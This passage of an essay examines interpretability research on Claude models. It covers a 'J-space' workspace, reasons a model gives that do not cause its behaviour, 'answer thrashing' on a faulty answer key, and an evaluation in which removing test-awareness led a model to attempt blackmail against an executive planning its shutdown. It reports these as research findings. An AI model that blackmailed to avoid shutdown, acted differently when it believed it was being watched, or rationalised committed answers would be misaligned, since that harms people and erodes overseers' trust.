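This is good evidence that what the model names comes from the J-space. Experiments that compare tasks needing the same information are more useful for understanding reasons. In one, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

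- Asked to name the language, the model said French.
- Asked for a famous author who wrote in the language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez.
- Asked to continue the passage, it carried on in fluent Spanish.
- Asked whether the passage switched language partway through, it still detected an inserted French sentence.

The results were similar across eight passages. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all four tasks, but it affected only the first two.

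A second experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. When the model continued the text, it broke lines in the right places, although no numbers appeared in its J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing the forties with the sixties in the J-space changed its answer to 65, but the same replacement did not change where it broke lines.

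So the same model can use a fact without being able to report it at that moment, and then report it when someone asks. This resembles the difference between balancing on a bicycle and describing how you do it. Gurnee and colleagues drew their comparison from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory that we become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop and test the neuronal version of the theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report changed partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

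The experiments help to separate reportable from automatic processing, but with some limits. The researchers suggest that we could define a process as automatic if it doesn't depend on the J-space, which would make it true by definition that automatic processing bypasses the J-space. The substantial finding is that one piece of information can drive two tasks by different routes, though the researchers can't yet predict which route an unfamiliar task will take. The lens also works only for concepts that a single token can name, so a concept that seems to be missing may be there in another form.

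A model might also report the contents of its J-space accurately and still be wrong about its reasons. Suppose someone asked the model why it continued the passage in Spanish, and it said it had been thinking of the passage as Spanish. This would be true, because the word "Spanish" was in the J-space. But when the researchers swapped the word, the model still continued in Spanish, so the thought wasn't the cause.

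The same may happen with addition. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. The model could presumably report those intermediate results, but they don't reveal how it added 4 and 17. If the two paths that Lindsey and colleagues found never reach the J-space, the model would have to get its explanation elsewhere, and textbooks are an obvious source.

### A reason for the wrong choice

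Gurnee and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles choice blindness. They first identified which of two options Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then wrote the opening of its answer, choosing the option it had not preferred, and let the model continue. The model argued for that option in 88% of cases. When the opening instead contained a factual error or an obviously wrong choice for someone else, the model argued for the error in only 3% of cases.

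Most of the people who received the wrong photograph didn't notice, but the model seems to have registered a conflict that it didn't mention. The word "BUT" appeared in its J-space just after the researchers chose the option it didn't prefer, much more strongly than when they chose the one it did. A model may argue for whatever its answer has already committed it to, so its arguments here are poor evidence of what it preferred. They may still be good arguments, since cheap food does have advantages.

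### A model that keeps writing 48

In these cases the model's words fit its behaviour too well, but a model's words can also fit its behaviour poorly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes "answer thrashing", in which a model switches back and forth between two answers during training.

The card's example is a problem about the area of a triangle. The model reaches the equation −½S = −12 and writes that S is 48. It then multiplies −12 by −2, gets 24, and states that the answer is 48. It says it keeps writing 48 by accident, apologises, and writes 48 again. It writes in capital letters that the answer is 24. After suggesting that a demon has possessed it, it says it will accept 48, then says it was joking and gives both numbers. It then writes that it will answer 48 because its fingers are possessed. Finally, it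 works through the equation once more, gets 24, and puts 48 in the answer box.

The correct answer is 24, but the answer key used in training was wrong, so 48 earned a higher reward. Writing 48 therefore had a selection rationale, although nothing counted in favour of it as an answer. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with faulty answer keys, but not in ordinary trial use.

To find the cause, its researchers used an attribution graph, which traced the answer back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. They also used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words. Given the activity at one token of the problem, the oracle described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. Both results suggest that the model had memorised the wrong answer and that the problem itself triggered it.

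A feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing. It was also active in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress, and Anthropic estimates that it was active for a relevant reason in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning attempts. A feature for admitting mistakes, usually slips in speaking or typing, was active in many thrashing transcripts. A feature for frustration was active in some of them, and also when the model got stuck on an integral and kept deriving I = I.

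In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's training. When it thrashes, Mythos Preview usually recovers and completes the task, but it sometimes gives up and returns something like an empty list.

The later card also revises the explanation. Faulty answer keys are not always the cause, because the model thrashes over things like variable names in code too. *Answer Thrashing* describes an example from the card in which the model tries to type "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but keeps producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". Anthropic now thinks the broader cause may be memorised sequences of any kind. So the model was rewarded for answering 48, but other cases may come from text it has seen or written many times.

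Averaged over 40 examples, patterns for emotions such as stubbornness and outrage rose when Mythos Preview first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing, and fell when it recovered. Patterns for calm and contentment did the opposite. Because the change came with the first error, it looks more like a response to the error than its cause, though it could help keep the thrashing going.

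### Weakness of will, compulsion or a slip

By the model's own account, thrashing doesn't meet Davidson's conditions for weakness of will, even though the model concludes that it should write 24 and then writes 48. A weak-willed person acts intentionally and believes that she could do otherwise. At first the model says that it is writing 48 by accident, which is one of the answers that reject Anscombe's question "Why?", so by its own account it isn't writing 48 intentionally. Later it announces that it will write 48, which sounds more like an intention, but by then it claims to be unable to write anything else. These statements may not be accurate, but they are the main evidence for calling the model weak-willed.

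Compulsion fits better, because the model notices the mistake, tries to correct it and fails. But Frankfurt's addict takes the drug because he craves it, and there is no sign that the model is drawn to 48 in that way, since it never mentions wanting the reward, for example. Mythos Preview also usually recovers, so its ordinary self-correction often works in the end.

The closest human comparison is probably a slip. The psychologist Donald Norman described capture errors, in which a familiar routine takes over from a less familiar one you intended, such as driving to work on a Saturday when you meant to go to the shops. Here a familiar problem triggers a familiar answer while the model is working out a different one. This also explains the variable names better than temptation does.

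Unlike the model, people usually get the word right on the second or third try. The model may keep failing because language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them. Once a model has written 48 several times, the text contains a series of failed attempts to write 24, and another failure continues the pattern.

To test the comparison with a slip, a researcher could ask for one less than the area. If the model has memorised only the response "48", it should be able to write 23. If it has also stored the belief that the area is 48, it may write either 23 or 47. The researcher could also correct the answer key in the instructions and tell the model that only 24 will earn a reward. A model that wrote 48 to earn reward should then stop, while one that was making a slip might keep writing 48.

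Writing 48 counts as merely causal behaviour until someone finds a consideration that the model was acting on. The model's training history explains why it wrote 48, but its own arithmetic was a reason not to.

### What a stated reason is worth

A stated reason that fits the behaviour is usually weak evidence of what produced that behaviour. A model that warns when a recipe contains raw egg and one that warns under every recipe would probably both cite salmonella to explain a warning about mayonnaise. Asking the further questions Graff has in mind wouldn't distinguish the two models if both had been trained on text about food safety.

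The stated reason is still a useful hypothesis. If egg is the reason, the warning should disappear when the egg is removed. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar with a test in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated that the situation was a test in 71% of its attempts and never tried to blackmail him. After the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its J-space, it called the situation a test in only 3% of attempts and tried blackmail in 13 out of 180.

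The model's suspicion therefore had some effect on what it did. The model also argued that blackmail was wrong, and in most attempts it still refused on those grounds after the suspicion was gone, so the suspicion wasn't needed for most of the refusals. Testing whether the moral argument was needed would take a separate experiment.

A conflict between a model's words and its behaviour is often more informative than agreement, because an explanation made up to fit the behaviour wouldn't conflict with it. For example, a model might say it warned about hummus because of the raw egg, which hummus doesn't normally contain. Asking it to list the ingredients may help to find the source of the error. If it lists egg, it may have made an honest mistake about the dish. If it lists only chickpeas, tahini, lemon and garlic, egg is unlikely to be why it warned.

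In the geometry problem, the model correctly wrote that the answer was 24 and that something other than its calculation kept producing 48. Its explanation involving demons and fingers was wrong, and presumably came from what people write when they keep making the same mistake. The protest is therefore good evidence of a conflict, though not of its cause. Acting on the protest would still have been worthwhile, because anyone who checked the calculation would have found that the answer key was wrong. Anthropic reports that signs of negative emotion have sometimes helped it find and fix poorly framed training tasks.
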